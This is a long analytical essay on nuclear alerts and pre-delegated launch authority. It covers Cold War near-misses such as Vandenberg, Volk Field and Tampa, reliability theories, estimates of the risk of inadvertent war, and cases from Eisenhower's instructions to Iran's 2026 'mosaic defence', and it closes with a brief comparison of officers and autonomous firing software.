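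The titles of popular retellings, such as NTI's *When a Bear Almost Set off WWIII*, exaggerate how close this came to a world war. The F-106 was built to shoot down bombers, and there were no Soviet bombers over Wisconsin. It is hard to see how the Soviets, who had no warning satellites, could have quickly noticed the aircraft in the air, though MeatEater suggests they might have. A more realistic danger was a crash on take-off, with pilots new to carrying nuclear weapons leaving a small field in a hurry. Another was that a pilot who believed the war had started might encounter one of the many American bombers then in the air.

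### The missile that never reached Tampa

On the morning of 28 October 1962, NORAD received a report that a nuclear missile from Cuba was about to hit Tampa, Florida. A radar operator had inserted a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba, and the officers in the control room thought the attack was real. Craig adds that the radar had picked up a satellite near Cuba at about the same time. The real object and the simulated attack therefore seemed to confirm each other.

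They discovered the mistake only when the explosion did not happen. That check was conclusive, but it is useful only if everyone waits for the result. The tape had simulated the kind of attack Kennedy had described on television six days earlier, when he said that the United States would regard any nuclear missile launched from Cuba against a country in the Western Hemisphere as a Soviet attack, "requiring a full retaliatory response". Since then SAC had gone to DEFCON 2.

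There were also reasons for calm. A single missile aimed at Tampa would have been a strange way to start a war against a country with hundreds of armed bombers ready to take off. The flight from Cuba is so short that the predicted time of impact would have passed before anyone could do much. A false report of missiles from the Soviet Union would have left half an hour, enough time for someone to make a bad decision.

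The alert made the operator's 1962 mistake with the test tape more dangerous, because the bombers and the president were ready to respond to it. The alert did not cause the mistake. Somebody made almost the same one in November 1979, with no crisis under way. These organisations had seventeen years to separate test tapes from live warning, so the repetition counts against the idea that they learned from trial and error.

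### October 1973

The next worldwide DEFCON 3 was partly a reaction to Egypt and Syria's surprise attack on Israel on 6 October 1973. American intelligence agencies had just assured Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state and national security adviser, that the two countries were not preparing to attack, according to the OSD Historical Office's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War*. By 24 October there was a ceasefire, but Egypt's Third Army was in serious trouble. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, told Washington that he might send troops unilaterally to separate the two sides.

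Burr (2009) reports that Kissinger and the defense secretary, James Schlesinger, ordered DEFCON 3 early the next morning to deter the Soviet Union from intervening. President Nixon, who was deep in the Watergate scandal, does not seem to have taken part. Burr and Kimball (2022) say in *Nuclear Threats and Alerts* that Nixon was drunk. They also think that Brezhnev was bluffing and that Kissinger and his colleagues overreacted. The alert disconcerted the Soviets, who did nothing in response.

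The National Security Archive reports that 99.5% of American intercontinental missiles were on high alert during this DEFCON 3, which was all but about five of the little over a thousand that SAC had. These missiles are nearly always ready to fire, so measuring the alert's effect on them would require the percentage for an ordinary day. The alert probably affected bombers and command posts more.

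Sagan claims that in 1973 military commands repeated accident-prone operations from 1962. He says the relevant procedures did not change after the Vandenberg launch, the rewiring at Malmstrom and the Tampa report, because senior officers either never heard about the problem or did not recognise it as one. Similarly, after civilians cancelled the armed airborne alert in 1968, SAC kept planning to fly nuclear-armed B-52s over the radar base at Thule in a future crisis.

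*The Limits of Safety* also describes a mishap during the 1973 alert. At Kincheloe Air Force Base in Michigan, mechanics repairing a klaxon accidentally set off the alarm for the whole base. B-52 crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines before the duty officer realised that the alarm was false and called them back. Mechanics could make this mistake on any day, so the alert probably did not cause it. But the alert did give the crews more reason to believe the alarm, as the 1962 alert had at Volk Field.

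The main test of whether the commands had learned by 1973 rests heavily on one scholar's research, and official secrecy makes it hard for anyone else to check how far they repeated earlier mistakes. In 2009 the Air Force released SAC's own chronology of the crisis but removed all mention of the DEFCON, saying that disclosure would cause "serious damage to the national security". Kissinger had not expected news of the alert to get out, but word spread from the units to reporters within about a day, and *The New York Times* explained the five DEFCON levels to its readers on 26 October 1973. Burr presents the deletion as an example of absurd secrecy.

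### What the near-misses can prove

Like the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, these incidents can count as successes or as warnings. One way to help decide between these interpretations is to ask whether a planned safeguard ended each incident.

| Incident | Role of the alert | What ended the danger | A planned safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas launch, Vandenberg | Made it dangerous | The Soviet Union did not react | No |
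| U-2 over Siberia | Made it much more dangerous | The U-2 turned back before a fight began | No |
| Minuteman rewiring, Malmstrom | Caused it | The crisis ended with no attempt to launch | No |
| False alarm, Volk Field | Made it dangerous, and may have caused it | A telephone call and a car on the runway | Partly |
| Test tape, Tampa | Made it more dangerous | No explosion followed | No |
| False alarm, Kincheloe, 1973 | Coincided with it | The duty officer recalled the crews | Probably |

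Craig agrees with Sagan that the near-misses effectively refute high-reliability theory, because he attributes the escapes to individual common sense, factors outside the organisation and "simple dumb luck". But common sense seems to support high-reliability theory, since an officer who telephones another base before he lets nuclear-armed aircraft take off is doing what a good safety culture is supposed to teach. Volk Field and Kincheloe are therefore evidence for both theories. Vandenberg and the U-2 flight are much better evidence for Sagan, because the American system had nothing in place to catch those mistakes.

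How close an incident came to disaster also depends on how many safeguards still worked. The Union of Concerned Scientists points out that in most past nuclear incidents only one or two things went wrong, while an accidental launch or explosion would require several failures. Many of the incidents were therefore not very risky in themselves, but they show that failures are routine. Each failure leaves fewer working safeguards for a crisis, when time pressure and confusion may weaken the rest.

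There were too few incidents to determine from their outcomes how risky they were. If each of the five in 1962 had independently had a 45% chance of ending in nuclear war, the probability of avoiding war in all five would still have been about 1 in 20 (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). The true chance was surely far lower, but we know this mainly from understanding each incident, and the fact that none led to war adds very little evidence.

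Peacetime records contain many more cases. Blair (2014), reviewing a book by the journalist Eric Schlosser, cites a document that lists at least 1,200 American nuclear weapons involved in incidents from 1950 through 1968, including 32 serious accidents. None of the weapons detonated at full scale, which Blair credits partly to safety engineers. For the 32 serious accidents, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 9% on the chance of a full-scale detonation per accident.

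That record mostly concerns the danger that a bomb will explode if someone drops it, whereas the danger in the incidents of October 1962 was mostly that a frightened staff would misread a missile test or a radar screen. The Atlas launch, the U-2 flight and the Tampa report would probably not appear on a list of damaged weapons. An ordinary two weeks in the same commands would be a better comparison, but nobody has searched the files of a quiet October as hard as Sagan searched those of 1962. Similar mistakes may well have happened all the time, as Bracken's count of later false alarms suggests.

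The evidence that the alert made mistakes more frequent is therefore weak. The evidence that it made their consequences more serious is stronger, because at DEFCON 5 the U-2's escorts would have carried conventional missiles and no armed missiles would have stood beside the Atlas. In SAC's favor, Craig notes that its B-52s flew some 20 million miles on airborne alert around the time of the crisis without one reported accident. He attributes this to money, discipline and attention from senior leaders, which he thinks tend to fade when danger seems remote. If he is right, a force that goes on full alert after decades of calm may do worse than SAC did.

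Some of the stories also depend on memory. Barry described his night at Volk Field 47 years later. John Bordne, a veteran who served on Okinawa, has told the United Nations that his missile site came close to launching during the crisis. In *Near Nuclear Launch*, George Mindling (2025), who worked on the same type of missile in Germany, argues that such a claim needs hard evidence, not just one or two witnesses. That seems sensible, so the table leaves out the Okinawa story. But testimony has sometimes proved valuable. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60* reports that participants at conferences from the late 1980s onwards revealed startling facts, such as the presence of Soviet tactical nuclear weapons in Cuba, and often had documents to support them. The evidence for Sagan's incidents falls somewhere between these two cases, and the Air Force's operational files on the crisis were still mostly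 secret in 2012.

Craig argues that if great powers keep having nuclear crises, an accident will sooner or later lead to nuclear war. He concludes that only a world government could remove the danger. The first claim holds if the risk in each crisis stays the same. With a 5% chance of war in each crisis (an invented figure), war becomes more likely than not after fourteen crises. But if each crisis frightens people into halving the risk of the next one, the total risk never exceeds about 10%, however many crises there are.

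Much therefore depends on whether anyone learns from these failures, and the record is mixed. Political leaders apparently learned from 1962, after which Washington and Moscow set up a direct line of communication and tightened their control over nuclear weapons. The commands that ran the missile tests, the alarm systems and the test tapes seem to have learned much less because, according to Sagan, the people who knew what had gone wrong had good reasons not to report it.

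## Does a higher alert always tighten coupling?

A higher alert does not always tighten coupling. Commanders raise an alert partly to protect their forces, and leaders whose forces can survive an attack have less reason to hurry. An alert can therefore speed up one part of a weapon network while slowing down another.

### Forces that can afford to wait

Launch on warning appeals to leaders mainly when they expect to lose their missiles if they wait. Ford (2010), in *Playing for Time on the Edge of the Apocalypse*, estimates that Russian land-based missiles would arrive about twenty minutes after a NORAD briefing. Sending the order and firing the American missiles would take five to ten minutes, which leaves the president perhaps ten minutes to decide.

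Dispersal relieves some of this pressure. An enemy can hope to destroy bombers on a few known runways, but it is much harder to hit them in the air or find a submarine at sea. By the late 1960s and early 1970s, Soviet planners apparently thought a first strike had little chance of success because American nuclear forces were too widely dispersed to destroy in one blow (National Security Archive, 2019).

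Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, seems to have preferred a buffer of extra missiles to a faster launch. A witness later recalled him telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning while he held the job, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough would survive an attack.

Some protective measures even make a weapon slower to fire. According to Ford, analysts believed that Soviet mobile missiles spent most of their time in garrisons. On warning of an attack, their crews would drive to surveyed positions in the field and only then prepare to launch, perhaps an hour or more later, whereas missiles in silos could launch within minutes.

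Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, argued that such weapons solved only part of the problem. In Ford's summary, Blair thought a large attack would wreck the headquarters and communications that leaders needed to direct retaliation. It would also destroy many silo missiles and unalerted bombers, so the surviving force could not hit all the targets in the war plan. He concluded that both governments would feel strong pressure to launch on warning, whatever their official policy.

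An episode from the late 1970s supports him. Harold Brown, President Carter's defense secretary, wanted an option to launch land-based missiles during an attack. According to the National Security Archive, SAC persuaded Brown that the war plan required bombers and submarine missiles as well. Submarines were supposed to let leaders wait, but planners had now included them in an option that leaders would have to choose within minutes. Still, it was only an option, and a Reagan directive later stated that the United States would not rely irrevocably on launch on warning. Ford proposes making the command system, as well as the weapons, able to survive an attack.

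Dispersal also makes the force harder to manage. Each extra airfield needs guards, weapons, communications and someone in charge, and headquarters has to keep track of them all. Five bases form 10 pairs in which one base could interfere with the other, while twenty form 190. Most pairs will never interact, but planners can't easily tell which ones will. The distance between bases loosens coupling, but the number of bases adds interactive complexity. If headquarters may lose contact with a distant base, it must either accept that some units will be unable to act or give the officers there more authority. The nuclear-armed interceptors that nearly took off from Volk Field in 1962 were there only because they had been dispersed.

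A measure that lets one government wait can make its opponent feel that it has little time left to act. American intelligence treated the dispersal of Soviet nuclear forces as a possible sign of a coming attack, and the American war plan of 1960 included an option to strike first.

### What aircraft carriers do well

A different objection is that well-run organisations can cope with the tighter coupling that alerts cause. It comes from Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and Paula Consolini, whose research on aircraft carriers and air traffic control gave rise to high-reliability theory.

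In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe flight operations at sea as the most extreme and least stable of all the activities they studied. An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, and they had expected officers to run it by the book. They were surprised by how flexible the daily work was.

The group found that these organisations shift between three ways of working. In routine periods, people follow rank and standard procedure. When the tempo rises, authority moves to whoever knows most about the task, who may be quite junior. In an emergency, people switch to roles they have rehearsed. This seems to answer Perrow's worry that a complex, tightly coupled system needs central and local control at once, because a carrier can have both at different times. If nuclear forces could do the same, an alert would be a change of tempo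 that trained people know how to handle.

Sagan doubted that these methods would carry over to nuclear forces. In Ford's account of his argument, decentralisation can undermine the discipline that a tightly coupled organisation needs, and training in routine safety procedures may not help with an event that nobody foresaw. Dulac and colleagues go further and deny that carriers are interactively complex. They quote La Porte and Consolini's remark that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", whereas by Perrow's definition nobody can know a complex system that well.

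Practice is probably the most important difference. A carrier's crew can launch and recover aircraft day after day, while worldwide nuclear alerts are very rare. A 2013 study of accidental war by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler lists cases of DEFCON 3 or higher only from 1962, 1973 and 2001. An American officer who served from 1974 to 1999 would not have experienced any of them.

Nuclear crews did practise. Blair recalled rehearsing launch on warning a hundred times between 1972 and 1974. Crews could drill their own tasks as often as sailors did, but they had far fewer chances to see what happened when the test ranges, reconnaissance flights, air defences and bombers all began operating differently in the same week.

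The carrier research was too narrow to settle that problem. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later look back at the work, notes that the researchers studied subunits that did not necessarily represent the whole organisation. Flight operations are only part of what a carrier does, and the carrier is only one part of a task force. So the research gives good reason to expect that a well-drilled bomber crew will perform well on alert. It offers much less evidence about whether one command will notice what another is doing, which was the difficulty in several of the 1962 incidents.

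### What kind of coupling?

Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, the engineers who criticised Perrow's pessimism, also argue in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that he defined coupling too vaguely to predict where accidents will happen. He put nuclear weapons, aircraft and military early warning among the complex, tightly coupled systems, which by his theory should have many accidents. But no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Perrow rated manufacturing as low in both complexity and coupling, yet oil refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates.

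Leveson and colleagues criticize Perrow for comparing systems with different hazards and for giving each industry a single rating, as if all its designs were alike. A toxic chemical plant is more dangerous than a teddy bear factory however its parts are connected. Perrow also wrote in a footnote that he might have inferred an industry's coupling from a rough idea of how often it had accidents. If he did, his chart cannot be used to explain those accidents.

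This objection is serious for Perrow's chart but weaker against the argument about alerts, which compares a force with itself before and after an order, so the weapons and the hazard stay the same. SAC's checklist is also useful evidence because anyone can read the order and see which steps it removes without knowing whether an accident followed.

The complaint about vagueness still applies, because engineers distinguish several types of coupling, including time, data and control coupling. Arming bombers in advance tightens time coupling, while making more crews depend on the same warning tightens data coupling. "The alert tightened coupling" could describe either change, even though they call for different remedies.

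Coupling also changes over the years. According to Ford, Sagan thought the American command system was not harmfully tight during the Cuban missile crisis but became tighter later, as it gained better sensors, computers and the ability to launch on warning. The only DEFCON 2 on record therefore took place in a looser system, and experience from 1962 may understate the effects of a full alert on later ones.

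### How much of the danger comes in a crisis?

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) estimates the risk of a war in which American or Russian leaders mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch what they think is a counter-attack. The paper estimates this risk from its parts because 37 years without such a war rule out only an annual risk above about 8%, with 95% confidence.

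They drew a fault tree, a diagram of the events that would have to occur together for this to happen. They assumed that false alarms arrive at random around a steady average rate. In simplified form, the calculation is:

rate of mistaken launches = rate of false alarms × chance that an alarm passes as serious × chance that leaders then launch

In the American procedure, NORAD calls a conference to investigate when one type of sensor, such as a satellite, detects a possible missile. This happened between 43 and 255 times a year from 1977 to 1983. If a second type of sensor also detects it, NORAD calls a more serious conference. This happened twice in some years and not at all in others. A final conference would bring in the president, but no American false alarm is known to have reached that stage.

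A crisis can remove one of these barriers. Barrett and colleagues, quoting Blair in a supplement, explain that NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, radar and intelligence about the enemy's intentions. Positive signs from any two were enough for high confidence that an attack was under way. In a severe crisis the intelligence is already alarming, so one false report from satellites or radar could be enough. NORAD was even prepared to count an unexplained sensor failure as a sign of attack, in case saboteurs had caused it.

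The paper therefore assumes that during a crisis a single alarm could pass as serious if staff failed to resolve it in time. If alarms take *y* minutes to resolve on average and leaders have *w* minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved when time runs out is e^(−w/y). The paper's central estimate for *y* is 3.5 minutes. American leaders would have about 20 minutes if the alarm suggested land-based missiles, and about 1 alarm in 330 would still be unresolved. They would have just over three minutes if it suggested missiles from a nearby submarine, and 40% of alarms would still be unresolved.

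The preprint gives an average annual risk of about 2%. If leaders never believed a false alarm in calm times, the average would fall to about 1%, so crises account for roughly half the risk. The median would fall from 0.9% to 0.3%, which puts the share from crises at about a third. These estimates are very uncertain, with a 90% range for the total of 0.02% to 7% a year.

The paper's inputs imply a crisis about once every 37 years, lasting about three weeks, so the two countries would spend only 0.16% of their time in one. If half the risk falls in that time, a day of crisis would be about 600 times as dangerous as an ordinary day.

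Much of that ratio depends on assumptions. The paper had no case of leaders facing such an alarm in a crisis, so it let the chance that they would launch range from 0 to 100%, with an average of 50%. For calm periods it had one case, a Norwegian research rocket that alarmed Russia in 1995, and the average was 33%. That difference multiplies the risk by only 1.5. Nearly all the rest of the ratio comes from how much more easily an alarm is taken as serious in a crisis. The paper's averages also imply about one mistaken launch for every three crises, which seems very high.

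The estimate could also be too low because a steady rate of false alarms leaves out any faults that an alert itself creates, such as the improvised rewiring at Malmstrom. Barrett and colleagues advise readers to pay more attention to ranges and trends than to particular values. Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, also warns that methods from nuclear power and spaceflight are hard to transfer to nuclear deterrence.

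The comparison between policies may be more reliable than the totals, and it bears on dispersal. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. If only one did, it would fall to 0.5%. A submarine at sea lets its own government wait, but patrolling close to the enemy's coast gives the enemy's government less time to decide. The paper warns that each country would need a way to verify the change, and that one might exploit the other's relaxed expectations to launch a surprise attack from close range. Barrett later recommended making Russian forces and command systems better able to survive an attack, so that Russia would have less reason to fear an American first strike.

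### Judging a particular measure

It makes more sense to judge each measure in an alert separately, by which link it tightened, which it loosened, and whether the people involved had practised the change.

| Measure | Tightened | Loosened | Practised? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arming the whole bomber fleet | Time from order to take-off, and dependence on central warning | Need to retaliate before bombs hit the airfields | Partly. Half the fleet was already on ground alert |
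| Moving interceptors to small airfields | Link between a local alarm and nuclear-armed aircraft | Dependence on a few main bases | Poorly, at Volk Field |
| Sending missile submarines close to an enemy's coast | The enemy's time to decide | Own need to fire early | Patrols are routine, but crisis patrols are not |
| Driving mobile missiles out of garrison | Dependence on field communications | Time from order to launch | Little public evidence |
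| Accepting warning from one type of sensor | Link between a single fault and the president | Time to decide, by about five minutes in Barrett and colleagues' estimate for land-based missiles aimed at the United States | Not in a real nuclear crisis, as far as is known |

The entries in a row do not cancel out. Giving up the second sensor gains five more minutes, which may help if an attack is real, but it removes the check most likely to expose a false alarm. Whether that is a good exchange depends on whether attack or error is the greater danger, and a government in a crisis may not know.

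Whether a measure tightens coupling can depend on how much people have practised it. A crew that has often flown from a small airfield will know alarms and telephone numbers there that a crew that arrived yesterday won't. If nobody can say whether people have practised a change, it is safer to assume that they haven't. It is also safer to treat a wartime software setting as unpractised if it has only been used on the test range.

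## What happens when authority to fire is handed down in advance?

An alert can activate permissions granted in advance. In March 1964 President Johnson agreed that Canadian forces could have American nuclear air defence weapons if there was a surprise attack or if DEFCON 1 was declared, according to an aide's meeting notes cited in *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012). Declaring DEFCON 1 would therefore have both raised readiness and released nuclear weapons to another country's air force.

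Leaders pre-delegate because an enemy may destroy their headquarters, or cut its communications, before they can give an order. The political scientist Peter Feaver, in *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), calls the resulting problem the "always/never" dilemma. Leaders want nuclear weapons always to work when ordered and never to go off otherwise, and measures that serve one aim tend to weaken the other. A lock that opens only with a code from the president helps with "never", but the weapon is useless if the president dies before sending the code. Giving the code to a general in advance solves that problem, but the general may use it by mistake.

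Like dispersal, pre-delegation has a mixed effect on coupling. It removes the separate decision at the top, but it can also give a president more time to decide, because retaliation no longer depends on his survival.

### Eisenhower's instructions

President Eisenhower first delegated authority to use nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, for air defence. He let senior commanders use them without asking him on targets in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, such as incoming bombers or a submarine about to launch missiles. According to the National Security Archive, he considered this "a very much less serious matter" because the targets were some distance from civilians.

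He then approved broader instructions for a few commanders, including the heads of SAC and of American forces in Europe and the Atlantic. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) lists the attacks that could bring them into force, including missiles from a submarine, a nuclear attack on the United States, and a major assault, nuclear or conventional, on a large American force abroad. If Warsaw Pact armies had overrun American troops in West Germany with conventional weapons, the commander in Europe could have replied with nuclear ones.

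The authority had several limits:

- A commander had to "make every effort" to consult the president first, as far as he could without losing his command.
- The authority lasted only until he could reach the president or a successor.
- If the Soviet Union attacked only American forces overseas, he could strike the attacking forces but could not automatically strike Soviet territory.
- Eisenhower did not want commanders to pass the authority further down, for example to an army commander in Europe, without his specific approval.
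- A 1957 draft, described in The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, limited the size and number of weapons to what was necessary and required an immediate report to the president.

Eisenhower repeatedly tightened the wording of the instructions so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He also wanted only six or seven commanders to read them, and each would have to certify that he had shown them to no one else. This secrecy gave up one of the usual benefits of pre-delegation, because instructions that an enemy doesn't know about can't deter him from trying to prevent retaliation by killing the president.

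The arrangement continued after Eisenhower left office. He and his aide General Goodpaster briefed John F. Kennedy on it the day before Kennedy's inauguration. Burr (2020), in *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War*, writes that Kennedy left it in place because he did not want to go against a major military decision by the commander of D-Day. Johnson approved a similar arrangement in March 1964, under the code name Furtherance. When Barry Goldwater, his opponent in that year's election, raised the subject, Johnson denied that any such authority existed, and he never corrected the record.

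Furtherance was seriously flawed because it directed retaliation against the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc, which Goodpaster took to mean every country allied with Moscow or Beijing except Yugoslavia. Yet the National Security Archive (2018) points out that the main American war plan already allowed strikes to be withheld from China, Albania, Bulgaria or Romania. A general acting for a dead president would therefore have had fewer choices than the president, and might have attacked China for something the Soviet Union had done.

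Johnson's advisers recommended changing this in October 1968, when Walt Rostow, the national security adviser, told him, "This was dangerous." Under the new instructions, commanders could strike only the country responsible, could respond on a limited scale, and would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. It is unclear how bad the old rule was, since much of the text is still secret and accounts differ. According to Burr, it called for a full nuclear response even to a conventional or accidental attack, while in the National Security Archive's later account it required confirmed nuclear explosions on American soil.

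An order written in advance can go out of date, and here a mismatch with the war plan took four years to fix. The secrecy probably contributed to the delay, since few people could compare the order with the plan. It is not publicly known whether American pre-delegation survives today. In 1998, the Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* cited unnamed sources as saying that some elements still existed.

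### When silence counts as evidence

A commander who has lost contact with his government has to work out why. The Joint Chiefs' order to the Atlantic commander, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, required him to identify every possible means of communication ahead of time and be ready to use them. He could "assume that an attack has occurred on the United States" only after establishing that communications were impossible. The censored parts may contain further conditions, but the public part requires no other evidence of an attack.

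Silence is weaker proof of an attack when communications often fail for other reasons. Suppose that on a calm day the chance of an attack is 1 in a million and the chance of an innocent breakdown that cuts off all contact is 1 in 1,000 (both figures are invented). If an attack would always cut contact, silence means an attack only about once in 1,000 cases. In a crisis, the chance of an attack might rise to 1 in 1,000, and silence would then mean an attack about half the time. But a crisis also overloads circuits and scatters units to unfamiliar bases. If breakdowns become ten times as common, the figure falls to about 1 in 11, yet a fixed rule treats silence the same way in all three cases.

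During the Gulf crisis of 1990–91, Saddam Hussein gave senior officers in his Special Security Organization advance authority to fire 25 Scud missiles with biological warheads and 50 chemical warheads, according to Sagan in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*. They were to fire at Israel if they believed that Israel or the American-led coalition had attacked Baghdad with nuclear weapons. They might conclude this from seeing the explosion or from losing every communication link with Baghdad.

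Neither sign was reliable. Coalition aircraft were bombing Iraqi communications anyway, as any modern air force would. On 28 January 1991 they also hit a large ammunition bunker outside Basra, and the explosion was so big that Soviet and Israeli officials, who had seen satellite data, asked Washington whether it was nuclear. After another explosion, someone announced over an open radio that "the blokes have just nuked Kuwait". An Iraqi officer watching from the ground, without satellite data, could certainly have mistaken such an explosion for a nuclear one.

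Nobody fired these weapons. That may reflect good judgement, fear of retaliation, or the fact that no huge explosion took place near Baghdad and the links never all failed. The episode is good evidence for Sagan's main point, that a leader who fears a strike on his capital will pre-delegate. Optimists about the spread of nuclear weapons had argued that such leaders would be too afraid of coups to do so. Saddam seems to have addressed both fears by delegating to officers from an organisation that guarded his regime.

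### The disputed case of submarine B-59

On 27 October 1962, American destroyers dropped small practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The American crews did not know that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The Soviet crew were exhausted by heat and bad air and had lost contact with Moscow.

Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought a war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down, talked to the political officer and to Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, and decided to surface. Popular versions add a formal vote in which Arkhipov alone refused, but Orlov did not describe one. In a 1997 talk, Arkhipov said the danger came after the submarine had surfaced, when American aircraft flew low over it, firing their guns and blinding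 the officers with searchlights. Some other Soviet veterans doubted that Savitsky came close to firing the torpedo.

The captains also disagreed about what they were allowed to do. Svetlana Savranskaya collected their recollections in *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005). Formally, only Moscow could authorise the torpedo. But Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines, remembered an admiral telling the captains before they sailed that they could use it if an attack made a hole in the hull. If he was right, the crews had spoken permission that contradicted their written orders.

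The case is better evidence of how unclear delegated authority can become than of one man preventing a nuclear war, which is too uncertain to establish. The four Soviet captains apparently went to sea with different understandings of their instructions. Eisenhower worried about such confusion among his own commanders, and sent a senior official to make sure they were of "one mind" about their instructions.

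### Perimeter and North Korea's law

The Soviet Union later built a system for passing on the order to retaliate after its leaders were dead. David Hoffman, who interviewed several of the people involved for *The Dead Hand* (2009), describes how Perimeter worked after it went on duty in 1985:

1. The leadership or the General Staff switched the system on in a crisis.
2. Sensors looked for the light, radiation and ground shock of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
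3. The system checked whether its links to the leadership still worked.
4. If there had been explosions and the links were dead, a few duty officers in a deep bunker could launch special command rockets.
5. As these rockets flew across the country, their radios sent launch orders to the nuclear missiles.

Soviet designers considered a fully automatic version of Perimeter, but Hoffman's sources said that the leadership rejected it and kept the officers in the bunker. This is the best-supported account of the original system, although people often describe Perimeter as a fully automatic doomsday machine. A Russian general said in 2011 that Perimeter was still on duty, but there is no reliable public description of how it works now or what its crew can decide.

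Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, thought the system made war less likely. A leader who received an unclear warning could switch it on and wait, instead of firing at once for fear of losing the chance. This is a strong argument for pre-delegation, but it depends on the leader trusting the system. Such a system can also discourage an attack on the leadership only if the enemy knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret.

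Yarynich also thought the officers might not fire. With half the world already destroyed, one of them might see no point in destroying the other half. This is a defect for a government that wants retaliation always to follow an attack. But the officers were also the last human check, and a mistaken launch order from them would have reached a large part of the Soviet missile force within minutes.

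North Korea made its policy public in a law of September 2022. The law puts the country's nuclear forces under Kim Jong Un's sole command, but adds that if an attack endangers the command system, a nuclear strike will follow "automatically and immediately" according to a plan decided in advance. The law doesn't specify whether a machine or officers with standing orders would launch the strike. Even a conventional attack could endanger the command system, and South Korea has openly planned to strike the North's leadership if the North uses nuclear weapons. Each side's threat may deter the other, but a limited strike near a North Korean headquarters could now meet the law's condition for a nuclear strike.

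### Iran's missile forces in 2026

The most recent public case involves conventional missiles and drones. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and an airstrike killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran's Revolutionary Guards, who control most of the country's missiles, had delegated authority far down the ranks before the war under a doctrine called "mosaic defence", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post (2026). Each commander had named successors spanning three ranks. One analyst told Reuters that the Guards developed the doctrine after watching Iraq's forces collapse during the American invasion of 2003.

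On the second day of the war, drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman and injured a foreign worker, The Jerusalem Post reported. Oman had been mediating between Iran and the United States. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, told Al Jazeera that the strike "was not our choice". As quoted in Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026), he described Iran's military units as "independent and somehow isolated" and said they were following general instructions given in advance. He added that the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets.

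President Masoud Pezeshkian went further on 7 March and apologised to Iran's neighbours. He blamed the strikes on the deaths of senior commanders, which had left the armed forces "leaderless", so they "had to act independently", according to MIA's *Iranian president apologizes for strikes on neighbouring countries* (2026). The Star (2026) reports that he suggested units had acted under "fire at will" instructions. He said they should no longer attack neighbouring countries unless those countries attacked Iran. But OPB's *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) notes that missiles and drones were flying toward Gulf states as he apologised.

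Part of the difficulty may have been that nobody clearly had the power to cancel the instructions. The Guards had answered only to Khamenei, as Fortune (2026) explains, and the strike that brought the advance instructions into use also removed him. Pezeshkian was one of three members of a temporary leadership council.

Iranian officials had good reason to give that account, since it let them apologise without taking the blame. Middle East Forum's *Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026) argues that Iran struck four Gulf countries within hours, too quickly for anything but a planned regional operation. A conservative member of parliament, quoted in The Nightly's *Hardliners pillory Iranian president after apology to neighbours over attacks*, rejected the apology because Iran had "not made a mistake". Araghchi had boasted on the second day that mosaic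 defence would let Iran decide when and how the war ended (The National, 2026).

These explanations are partly compatible. Leaders may have planned attacks on the Gulf states and left the choice of targets to local units, which then hit a port in Oman that the leaders would have spared. The units may also have been cut off mainly from the politicians. Reuters' sources said the Guards were involved in every major decision, which suggests their own command was still working. Officials have confirmed that units had advance instructions, but no one has publicly confirmed that any particular crew fired after losing contact. In July, Hilotin (2026) was still asking who was directing Iran's response in *Chaos in Iran's chain-of-command, questions swirl over who really controls Tehran*.

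### An officer or a rule in software

A drone that keeps selecting and attacking targets after it loses its radio link is also operating under authority given in advance. Air defence crews have long had similar permissions for conventional missiles, but in the drone's case a program controls the firing instead of a person. The evidence about officers comes from real crises, but much of what follows about software is projection.

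An officer with authority to fire judges on the spot whether the condition for firing is met, whereas with software, engineers and commanders make most of that judgement beforehand, when they decide which sensor readings will count. This can be an improvement. A nuclear explosion produces a characteristic double flash, and a sensor designed to detect it would be less likely than a frightened officer to mistake a burning ammunition dump for an atomic bomb. But many conditions are harder to specify. Eisenhower's commanders had to "make every effort" to reach the president, and a programmer would have to turn this into a number of failed calls. He would also have to define a "major" American force, and the program would follow his choices exactly, even if they were bad.

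The strongest argument for software is that it doesn't panic or exceed its written authority. The officers at Malmstrom who rigged their missiles in 1962 exceeded theirs, and Savitsky might have too, if he really meant to fire. Ketov remembered a rule that permitted the torpedo only after an attack had holed the hull. A program following that rule would not have fired, because the hull was intact. But if the rule had been "explosions close by and no contact with Moscow", a program would have fired while the officers were still talking, because Savitsky's submarine met both conditions.

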